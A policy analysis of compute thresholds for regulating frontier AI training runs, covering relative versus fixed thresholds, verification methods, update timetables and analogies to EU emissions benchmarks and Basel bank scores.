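Satellites can detect large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do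 better.

They consider the search for hidden facilities the weakest part of enforcing an AI treaty, but it is a smaller problem for finding R, because the largest run in the world needs a very large facility. Enforcing a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, which one of the proposals they compare would impose, requires finding small ones too. Running at 40% of its top speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four years to match Grok 4's 5 x 10^26 FLOP, and by then someone would probably have completed a larger run.

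A government that hides a site could do more. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A facility at the top of that range could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months, but would need more than two years to complete 3 x 10^27 operations. They also calculate that about a million AI chips have unknown owners. If those chips were all as fast as H100s and worked together in one place, they could complete 3 x 10^27 operations in three months, but gathering them secretly would be very difficult.

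A developer could instead spread a run over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections between continents. Stanford HAI puts Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, 300 times as many, so the method is still far from the frontier. If it improves, satellite images will become much less useful for estimating the size of the largest run.

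Present methods are fairly good at exposing exaggerated claims. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A run that takes three months at Colossus 2 would take more than three and a half years at Horinger. If a company claimed to have finished that run at Horinger in six months, foreign governments could reject the claim without inspecting the site.

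They are much worse at exposing a concealed run at a known site. From outside, a data centre doing one run of 2 x 10^27 FLOP over three months looks much like one doing ten smaller runs, or answering users' questions, over the same period. Power records can't be used to tell training from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would lead to false alarms. Software running inside the data centre can do better. It has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Billing records don't exist where a company trains on its own chips.

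On-site inspection is the only method available now that could find such a run. Inspectors would compare the declared runs with the site's chips, power use and job records. Only a few sites could hold the largest run, so a small inspectorate could visit them all. The host government would still have to admit the inspectors, and it could help the company prepare false records. Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance is meant to detect active deception. It includes short-notice visits and tests on samples of the hardware, but they don't consider it feasible yet.

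Better methods are some years away. In one, the developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used, and an inspector repeats parts of the run and checks whether the results match. The inspector would have to do this on a cluster that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets. Another method uses counters in the chips. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner with access to the chip's internal software might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work began at the start of 2027, they would come into wide use between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035, and a treaty signed before then would have to rely on inspectors.

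## Calculating what the rule lets through as the frontier grows

A relative threshold may cover roughly the same number of models each year, but the models it leaves out keep getting more capable. How quickly they improve depends on the distance factor k, the frontier growth rate g and the rate of algorithmic progress a.

### How fast the limit rises

If the largest run today is R and the largest runs grow by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is:

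threshold = R x g^t / k

A model as large as today's record leaves the band when the threshold reaches R, which happens when g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives the time it stays covered:

years in the band = ln k / ln g

With k = 10 and g = 5, this is 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. With k = 3.2 it is about 9 months, and with k = 32 it is about 26 months.

That calculation follows a single model as the frontier moves past it. Developers also train new models just below the threshold, and these benefit from both a higher limit and better algorithms. Effective compute accounts for both effects by multiplying the computation used in training by the gains from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms improve by a factor of a = 3 each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP next year will be equivalent to 3 x 10^26 FLOP with this year's algorithms.

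The table compares three rules that start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, assuming g = 5 and a = 3. The third rule divides the threshold by a each year.

| Rule | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Yearly growth in effective compute just below the threshold | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | a = 3 | 27 |
| Relative, k = 10 | 1.25 x 10^28 | g x a = 15 | 3,375 |
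| Falling | 3.7 x 10^24 | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |

After three years, the relative rule exempts models with over 300 times the effective compute of the largest run at the start, while the fixed rule exempts models with almost three times that run's effective compute.

A regulator may find it more useful to know how soon a developer could match today's best model while staying below the threshold. If every developer has the same algorithms, this takes ln k / ln a, or 25 months, under a fixed threshold and ln k / ln(g x a), or 10 months, under the relative threshold. It never happens under the falling threshold. The relative rule covers today's best model for 17 months, so for the last seven of those months it covers that model but not a new one of equal ability.

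### The values of g and a in 2026

The long-run estimates of g are 4 since 2010 and 5 for leading language models since 2020. But the largest known run has not grown since Grok 4 in mid-2025. If the next record is 10^27 FLOP in mid-2027, the largest run will have doubled in two years, which makes g about 1.4. At that rate, a model as large as today's record would stay in the band for almost seven years with k = 10. Companies may have completed larger runs in secret, so the true g is probably higher.

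The most careful recent measurement gives a low figure for *a*. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they give a factor of about 44 over six years, or *a* = 1.9.

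Progress at the frontier is probably faster, because leading companies keep their best methods secret and many methods work better in large runs. The biggest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used only 10^19 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of the effect of scale, where a new method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If the benefit rises evenly between those sizes on a logarithmic scale, a run of 10^24 FLOP would still gain a factor of about 3. Developers just below a relative threshold with k = 10 would therefore get most of the leader's gains. But a falling threshold eventually reaches much smaller runs, which benefit less, so lowering it at the frontier's rate of progress would make it too strict.

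Training after pretraining can also raise a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. On one of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

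In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To calculate this loss, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a test text and averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.

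*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

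Multiplying a by seven would be a mistake, because loss also falls when developers use more computation, and OpenAI's chart does not show how much each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against FLOP, which would help separate a from g. The earlier period also can't have been normal. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year in that period, and loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then a rate 7.1 times as fast would require growth of 15^7.1, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

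The likelier explanation is that progress in pretraining at OpenAI was unusually slow before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. Averaged over the period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by just under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. The measurement may also be flawed. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that this produced the shape of the curve, but doubts it.

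There is better reason to expect a to rise from now on. Anthropic's safety policy defines a "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company has already met that definition, although Anthropic says only that it may do so imminently. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed everywhere, each year would bring two years of gains, and a = 3 would become a = 3² = 9.

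The table shows what these estimates imply for a threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run.

| Assumption | g | a | Yearly growth below a fixed threshold | Yearly growth below a relative threshold | Months to match today's best model below a fixed threshold | Months to match it below a relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve as in Patel and Han's small runs | 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 43 | 12 |
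| The record doubles every two years | 1.4 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 25 | 19 |
| Starting example | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 5 | 9 | 9 | 45 | 13 | 7 |

A drafter who sets k = 10 can therefore expect developers to match today's best model with training runs below the threshold within 7 to 19 months. A relative threshold behaves more like a fixed one when the largest training run grows more slowly.

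### The case for accepting the rise

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply the main argument for concentrating on the frontier anyway. They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into computation, and algorithms turn the computation into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

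Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 to train in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead.

If a = 3 and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. An ability that costs $1 billion to produce today would cost about $240 million next year, $57 million in two years and $14 million in three. By then, developers who still spend $1 billion will have more capable models.

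Large investors therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and testing their models gives the government time to prepare. These investors' stronger models can also help, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

How much time the government has before uncovered developers acquire the ability depends on k. To get T years of warning, the drafter needs:

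k = (g x a)^T

With g = 5 and a = 3, two years of warning require k = 225. The rule of thumb based on Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 35 new covered models a year for a band that wide, and probably understates the number. With k = 10, the government has at most ten months of warning, or four if the leader takes six months to notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

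Their argument also concerns the biggest spenders, whereas the threshold depends on the largest training run. The two differed in 2026, when some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP. A leading company can introduce a new ability in an efficient model just below the threshold, and the government would get no warning. The law could close this gap by requiring any company with a covered model to test its smaller models too.

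### The case against it

Suppose training a model that can help someone build a biological weapon takes 10^26 FLOP in the first year. At a = 3, training such a model takes 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP three years later, while the relative threshold has risen to 1.25 x 10^28 FLOP. A law meant to control that ability would then exempt models far stronger than the one that prompted it, even though the existence of larger models would not make them any safer.

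The two sides disagree about how quickly defences improve. Those who accept a relative threshold assume that a model's danger depends on how far attackers are behind defenders. This holds over time only if defences keep up with the models just below the threshold, whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year in the starting example. Those who want an absolute threshold assume that defences improve slowly or not at all, so a given ability stays about as dangerous as when it first appeared.

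The right assumption probably varies with the danger. In computer security, a defender can use a stronger model to find a flaw and then distribute a patch, though the patch protects only those who install it. Biology looks much less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. A new treatment also needs trials and factories, which a better model does not provide by itself.

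No general compute threshold would catch every biological danger. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a protein-prediction model that needed about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3 in the same year.

### How quickly open-weight models follow

Open-weight models provide a test of both arguments because developers cannot withdraw them after release. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). The corresponding figure for the best models of any kind is 16.6 points a year.

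These figures support the claim that leaders stay ahead. If both trends continue, the gap grows by 3.3 points a year, and open-weight models fall about two and a half months further behind the frontier each year. A defender with access to the best closed models would keep an advantage over an attacker who relies on open ones.

Open-weight models improve at 80% of the frontier's pace, so an ability that appears at the frontier when open-weight models are 10 points behind reaches them about nine months later. That may be enough time for defenders to patch important software, but it is much too short to develop most new medicines.

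The evidence covers only 18 months and only general ability. If a developer has removed biological data from an open-weight model's training set, for example, a high overall score is weak evidence of the model's usefulness for weapons. Even so, the figures support examining frontier models early more strongly than they support dropping every duty once the frontier has advanced.

### A threshold that falls as algorithms improve

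One way to hold ability constant is to lower the threshold by formula. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a FLOP threshold could fall over time based on new models' performance on standard benchmarks. They compare this with dollar amounts in American law that rise automatically with the consumer price index.

They leave the formula open, but in one possible version, the regulator would record the benchmark score that a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP achieves in the first year. Each year afterwards, it would set the threshold at the compute used in the smallest training run that has produced the same score. If a developer reached that score with 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP in the second year, the threshold would fall to that figure.

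The first difficulty is that the rule misses the model that reveals the improvement, because that model was below the old threshold. The regulator could avoid this by lowering the threshold in advance at the expected rate and correcting it later. The second difficulty is that companies can train small models specifically for the chosen benchmark. These models would reach the score without the general ability it is meant to indicate, so the threshold would fall too quickly.

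Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and Lorica notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses everything a model gains at that stage. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that, among models with the same loss, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate for open-weight models. A threshold that fell only in line with pretraining efficiency would therefore still let uncovered models become more capable.

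Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz explains that it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and on the data the developer uses. A developer could also make its model's loss worse on purpose. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinitely bad loss but may be extremely capable. A benchmark score measured after all training is a better basis for the formula, as long as the regulator keeps some of the questions secret.

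The main drawback of a falling threshold is the number of developers it brings in. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. On that estimate, the lower threshold and cheaper hardware would together reduce the cost of a run at the threshold to about $1 million after three years, which many universities and small companies could afford. The duties at such a threshold would have to be cheap to meet, or apply only to models that a short test had identified as dangerous.

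### California's test of equivalence to a 2024 model

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 tried to achieve the same result without a formula, by testing whether a model could be expected to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Developers would have compared the models using common benchmarks for the general performance of leading models. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this test was meant to keep the bill from becoming obsolete as algorithms improved.

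At a = 3, the smallest run that met the test would have fallen from 10^26 FLOP in 2024 to 3.7 x 10^24 in 2027 and 1.4 x 10^23 in 2030. No regulator would have needed to calculate these figures, but each developer would have had to judge, before training a model, whether it would meet the test. The wording named no benchmarks, and the 2024 model that developers had to compare theirs with may never have existed. Epoch AI's list contains no model released that year with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

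A minimum training cost of $100 million later replaced this test and moved the rule in the opposite direction. The performance test added models because it was an alternative to the compute threshold, while the cost test removed them because it was an additional condition. If $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP in one year and hardware improves at its usual rate, it buys 2.7 x 10^26 FLOP three years later, and runs between those sizes are then exempt. The effective compute of exempt models would have grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year, which is faster than under a fixed threshold but much slower than the factor of 15 under the relative threshold.

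*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that the cost figure was part of the statute, so only the legislature could have changed it, but a state agency could have reset the FLOP figure starting in 2027. A future law could fix the original test by naming an actual reference model, publishing its scores and letting a regulator issue a yearly FLOP figure that developers could rely on. The test would then closely resemble Anderljung and colleagues' falling threshold.

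### Which duties suit a relative threshold

Reporting and audits suit a relative threshold because their main purpose is to discover what new models can do. A regulator learns more from the first model with a new ability than from the twentieth. By the time the frontier passes a model, the regulator already has its report and test results. The rising threshold then frees staff to examine newer models, as the drafter intended.

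But if an audit finds a dangerous ability, the safeguards should depend on that ability. A developer whose model can help with a biological weapon should keep its safeguards even as other models grow larger. The same safeguards should apply to later models that show the ability, including those below the threshold. Otherwise the government would find the danger in frontier models and stop controlling it within a year or two.

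A relative threshold works badly for a ban. If the law prohibited any training run above R / k, nobody could legally set a new record, so R would stop growing and the threshold would in effect become fixed. Better algorithms would still make permitted models more capable. An illegal run could also raise the limit for everyone if the formula counted it. The limit could instead be set above the record, at 2R for example, but each run at the limit would then double the limit, and ten such runs would raise it about a thousandfold. A government that wants to stop developers from reaching a particular ability needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

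Security against theft also needs an absolute threshold. A duty to secure a covered model until its developer deletes it protects that model, but not an equally capable one that another developer trains below the relative threshold ten months later. A thief would steal the less protected one. The duty could reasonably end when anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities, because theft would then give the thief nothing new.

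## Writing the rule for updates and limiting its movement

A law that uses a relative threshold has to specify when the threshold changes and which training runs each change affects. It also needs some way to keep a single run from moving the threshold too far.

### How often to recalculate

Under the sample rule in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a new threshold takes effect on the day the regulator measures the largest run. In practice, it would take effect later. Suppose developers have until mid-January to report every run they finished by 31 December. The regulator checks the largest figure, publishes the new threshold on 31 January and applies it from 1 April. By then the measurement is three months old, and it keeps ageing until the next update.

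If the largest training run grows during that time, the threshold ends up further below it than lawmakers intended. The table shows the effective distance factor when k = 10 and the largest run grows fivefold a year.

| Timetable | Age of the measurement while the threshold applies | Effective k at the start | Effective k at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, in force the day after publication | 1 to 4 months | 11 | 17 |
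| Quarterly, with two months' notice | 3 to 6 months | 15 | 22 |
| Yearly, with two months' notice | 3 to 15 months | 15 | 75 |

A drafter can allow for the delay by choosing a smaller k. With quarterly updates and two months' notice, k = 5.5 gives an effective factor of about 10 on average. But if the frontier stops growing, as the public record did after mid-2025, the effective factor stays at 5.5 and the rule covers fewer models than the drafter wanted.

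Notice matters mainly when the threshold falls. A rise only removes duties, so nobody needs time to prepare for it. American administrative law already waives the usual waiting period for rules that relieve a restriction. The AI law could therefore let a rise take effect at once and delay a fall by six months.

An American agency could not normally keep to a quarterly timetable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that to amend a regulation, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then usually wait another 30 to 60 days. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did with the 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip controls, but an agency would find it hard to justify a routine update as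 an emergency.

Congress can avoid the problem by writing the formula into the statute and ordering the agency to publish the result by a set date, without the usual rulemaking procedure. Explicit wording has become more important since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that calculates R / 10 because a statute tells it to is in a much safer legal position than one that derives a number from a phrase like "the most advanced models".

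The statute should also specify what happens if an update is late. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have kept its original FLOP figure in force until the state agency adopted a new one. A relative rule could likewise keep the last published threshold in force. While the largest training run keeps growing, a late update would leave too many models covered, but the rule would not lapse.

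Automatic updates do not help if the unit of measurement becomes outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years. The law should therefore require a review of the formula every few years, separate from the routine recalculation.

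### Runs that straddle an update

A duty to notify the regulator before training works only if the regulator has fixed the threshold before the run starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that if companies cannot tell whether the rule covers them, some will do more than the law requires out of caution and others will break it by accident. Most legal systems also forbid punishing people under a rule they could not have known when they acted.

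Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP in February and rises to 3 x 10^26 on 1 April. A developer starts a run of 2 x 10^26 on 1 February and finishes in June. If the threshold at the end of training applies, the developer has to guess in February whether someone else is about to set a record. It also has a reason to delay finishing until after an expected rise. If the threshold at the start applies, the developer knows it must notify the regulator, but a rival that starts an identical run on 2 April has no duties.

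The law can reduce this unfairness by treating duties during training separately from duties before release. The threshold at the start of a run would determine whether the developer must notify the regulator and secure the model during training. If the threshold had risen above the size of the run by the time it finished, the developer would not have to undergo an examination before release. If the threshold fell during training, the developer would take on no new duties.

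The rule should also cover runs that are extended and runs that are started early to keep a higher threshold. If a developer plans a run of 0.9 x 10^26 under a threshold of 10^26 and then decides to extend it to 1.2 x 10^26, it should have to notify the regulator before the total passes the threshold. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to plan low. If the threshold can fall, a developer might also begin a nominal run before it does. The law could prevent this by applying the threshold in force at the start of a run for only one year.

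### Whether the threshold may fall

A threshold based on the largest training run to date does not normally fall, because later runs can only match or raise the record. It may still have to fall if the regulator discovers an error. If an audit finds that a company reported 3 x 10^27 FLOP for a run that used 10^27, the threshold should return from 3 x 10^26 to 10^26 for new runs. Developers that trained models with 2 x 10^26 FLOP before the audit relied on the published threshold and should keep their exemption, but the company that filed the false report should not.

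A drafter might also want the threshold to fall after an expensive failure. The law could count only runs from the past three years, so a huge run that produced a poor model would stop affecting the threshold after three years. But the threshold could also fall because progress had paused. If no developer beat a record for three years, the record would expire, and the rule would suddenly cover older and smaller models that had become no more dangerous.

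### How one outsized run can free everyone else

Suppose five developers have completed runs of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 x 10^26 FLOP. With k = 10, the threshold is 6 x 10^25, and the rule covers all five. A sixth developer then completes a run of 6 x 10^27. At the next update the threshold rises to 6 x 10^26, and only the two largest runs reach it. The other four developers can then train models of the same size as before without any duties.

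The sixth run would cost about $4.2 billion at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. Few companies would spend that much just to move a threshold, but an ordinary commercial run of that size would move it too.

Measuring from the third-largest developer's best run almost removes the problem. Before the sixth run, that developer's best is 4 x 10^26, so the threshold is 4 x 10^25. After it, the top three developers' best runs are 6 x 10^27, 6 x 10^26 and 5 x 10^26, so the threshold rises only to 5 x 10^25 and all six runs remain covered. The threshold would reach 6 x 10^26 only if three developers each completed a run of at least 6 x 10^27.

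The law should rank developers, not runs, because one company could complete three very large runs. It should also treat companies under common ownership as one developer, or the leader could divide its runs among subsidiaries.

This protection makes the band wider. After the sixth run, the threshold is a 120th of the largest run instead of a tenth. The rule of thumb fitted to Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a band that wide would cover 31 or more new models a year, at least twice as many as with k = 10. If the leader has made a real advance, the regulator will spend much of its time on models far behind the leader's until two other developers catch up.

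A smaller k can correct the starting point but not the later gap. With k = 6.7, the threshold starts at 6 x 10^25, as it does under the original rule, but rises to only 7.5 x 10^25 after the sixth run. The regulator also needs accurate figures from three developers instead of one, and a merger can lower the threshold. If the developer with 5 x 10^26 had bought the one with 4 x 10^26 before the sixth run, the developer with 3 x 10^26 would have moved into third place, and the threshold would have fallen by a quarter.

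### Covering whatever exceeds the lower of two thresholds

One compromise is to cover any model that exceeds the lower of two thresholds, one relative to the largest training run and one fixed at 10^26 FLOP. This rule seems to follow the frontier while still covering every model above 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how its threshold changes as the largest run grows, with k = 10, and compares it with a rule that uses the higher of the two.

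| Largest run (FLOP) | Relative threshold | Lower of 10^26 and the relative threshold | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^26 | 5 x 10^25 | 5 x 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 5 x 10^27 | 5 x 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 x 10^26 |
| 2.5 x 10^28 | 2.5 x 10^27 | 10^26 | 2.5 x 10^27 |

The relative part of the lower-of-two rule matters only while the largest run is below 10^27 FLOP, when it adds models to the covered list. Once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, the rule becomes a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, so a run only twice that size would bring the rule to this point.

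No choice of numbers avoids this. When the largest run is 5 x 10^27, a model of 2 x 10^26 is above the fixed number of 10^26 but outside the band. If the rule covers that model, the list grows as it would under any fixed threshold, to a median of 81 models by the end of 2028 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. If the rule leaves it out, models above 10^26 are no longer guaranteed to be covered. The higher-of-two rule leaves it out, which keeps the list short.

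The lower-of-two rule protects fully against outsized runs. In the example with six developers, the threshold would rise from 6 x 10^25 to 10^26 and stop there, so all six would remain covered.

### Two tiers, or a cap on the yearly rise

A law can have both a guarantee and a short list if it attaches different duties to each. Every developer above a fixed number would notify the regulator, secure the model and report incidents, while only those near the frontier would undergo a full examination. The lighter tier would grow every year but take little of the regulator's time. If the regulator spends two working days a year on each of 81 models, it needs about 160 working days, roughly what a team of four spends on one two-month examination.

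The heavy tier must start at a higher threshold than the light tier. If the largest run is 5 x 10^26 and k = 10, the heavy tier would start at 5 x 10^25, below a light tier that starts at 10^26. The drafter could start the light tier at 10^25, as the EU does, or use a smaller k for the heavy tier.

Even with two tiers, an outsized run can move the upper threshold. In the example, all six developers would keep their light duties, but four would no longer face examinations. The regulator would still know about the four developers' models, and the law could let it order an examination when an incident report or a short test gave it reason to.

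A cap on the yearly rise delays the effect of an unusually large training run. If the threshold can at most triple in a year, it rises from 6 x 10^25 to 1.8 x 10^26 at the first yearly update after the sixth run, and all six developers remain covered. At the second update it reaches 5.4 x 10^26, and only two developers remain covered. The cap gives the regulator an extra year to examine the other four developers' models or ask the legislature to intervene.

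A tight cap also slows the threshold when growth is real. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the cap lets the threshold only triple, the effective distance factor rises from 10 to 46 in three years. The threshold then rises at the rate the cap allows instead of tracking the frontier. This may be an advantage for someone worried about how much the rule loosens. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute of models just below the threshold would grow ninefold a year instead of fifteenfold.

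The law must state whether any unused part of the permitted annual rise carries over to later years. Suppose the threshold can rise at most threefold a year, and the largest training run stays the same size for two years and then grows tenfold. With carry-over, the threshold could rise 27-fold in the third year, so the cap would not restrain the jump. Because a long pause followed by a jump is realistic, unused rises should expire.

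| Rule | Threshold after the sixth run (FLOP) | Runs covered, out of six | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, k = 10 | 6 x 10^26 | 2 | One developer can free the others |
| Third-largest developer, k = 10 | 5 x 10^25 | 6 | Covers models far behind the leader |
| Lower of 10^26 and the relative threshold | 10^26 | 6 | The list keeps growing |
| Two tiers, k = 10 for the upper one | 10^26 and 6 x 10^26 | 6, of which 2 have heavy duties | Four developers lose their heavy duties |
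| Largest run, at most tripling each year | 1.8 x 10^26, then 5.4 x 10^26 | 6, then 2 | Lags behind real growth |

A drafter can combine these devices. Suppose the light duties start at 10^25 and the heavy ones at the third-largest developer's best run divided by 3.2. The upper threshold would then rise from about 1.3 x 10^26 to 1.6 x 10^26 after the sixth run, and all six developers would keep their heavy duties.

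### The EU's emissions benchmarks

For years, the EU's emissions trading system has used a relative rule with limits on its movement. Factories and power plants in the system need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Industrial plants get some allowances free, and 54 benchmarks determine how many. The emissions of the cleanest 10% of producers determine each benchmark, and plants that emit more must buy allowances for the difference (European Commission, 2026).

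*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) contains the benchmarks for 2026 to 2030. For each one, the European Commission calculated the average emissions of the best tenth of plants in 2021 and 2022 and compared it with a starting value for 2007 and 2008. It converted the difference over those 14 years into a yearly rate of reduction, then applied that rate over 20 years. EU law limits the total cut to between 6% and 50%.

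These limits can matter more than the measurements. The benchmark for heat started at about 62.3 allowances per terajoule, and the best tenth of plants now average 7.2, a fall of 88% in 14 years. At that rate, the fall over 20 years would be 126%, which would put the benchmark below zero. The 50% limit instead sets it at 31.2, more than four times the best plants' average. For hot metal, the molten iron used to make steel, the compulsory 6% cut has the opposite effect. It sets the benchmark at 1.248 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, below the best plants' average of 1.360. A cap on an AI threshold's movement would likewise override the formula if training runs grew much faster than the drafter expected.

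The update was also late. The benchmarks apply from 1 January 2026, but the Commission did not open its public consultation until May or adopt the values until 26 June. Companies operated for almost half a year without knowing how many free allowances they would get. National governments had submitted the data in September 2024, and the Commission then spent time checking them and asking for corrections. By 2030, the newest measurements behind the benchmarks will be eight years old. Emissions change slowly enough for this to be tolerable, but if the largest training run grew fivefold a year, even a four-year-old figure for R would be too small by a factor of 625.

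The formula also did not end the political argument. Refindustry's *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the heat and fuel benchmarks each fell by 34%. Carbon Market Watch's *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026), a campaign group's response to the consultation, praises the Commission for keeping the process "rules-based" despite continuous attacks from stakeholders. But the Commission also proposed a concession to the industries that had complained. According to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), the proposal would keep the data and the method but change the maximum yearly rate for the heat and fuel benchmarks, releasing about 80 million more free allowances. A cap on an AI threshold's movement would be just as tempting a target for political pressure, because changing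 one number can alter the result while the formula appears intact.

The hot metal benchmark applies to steel plants that use direct reduction, a newer process, but the Commission leaves those plants out when it calculates the benchmark. An AI law could usefully treat an outsized training run the same way. It would cover the model but leave the run out of the threshold calculation until another developer had completed a run at least half as large.

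### The Basel scores for large banks

Bank supervisors use a relative measure to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a standard agreed by central banks and supervisors from many countries, sets out the calculation. For each of 13 indicators, such as total exposures or payments handled, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

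score = 10,000 x bank's amount / total for the sample

A bank with 3% of the total for an indicator scores 300 on that indicator. Supervisors combine the indicators into an overall score, and a bank that reaches 130 goes on the list. They repeat the calculation every year and review the method every three years. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, states that the cut-off has been fixed since the end of 2012.

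A rule that divides by a total is less sensitive to one very large run than a rule that divides by the maximum. Suppose an AI law covered every run with at least 5% of the combined computation of the leading runs. In the earlier example, the five original runs total 20 x 10^26 FLOP, and all of them qualify. The sixth run raises the total to 80 x 10^26, and the runs of 3 x 10^26 and 2 x 10^26 no longer qualify. With the largest run as the reference and k = 10, four of them no longer qualify. The 5% rule could also never cover more than 20 runs.

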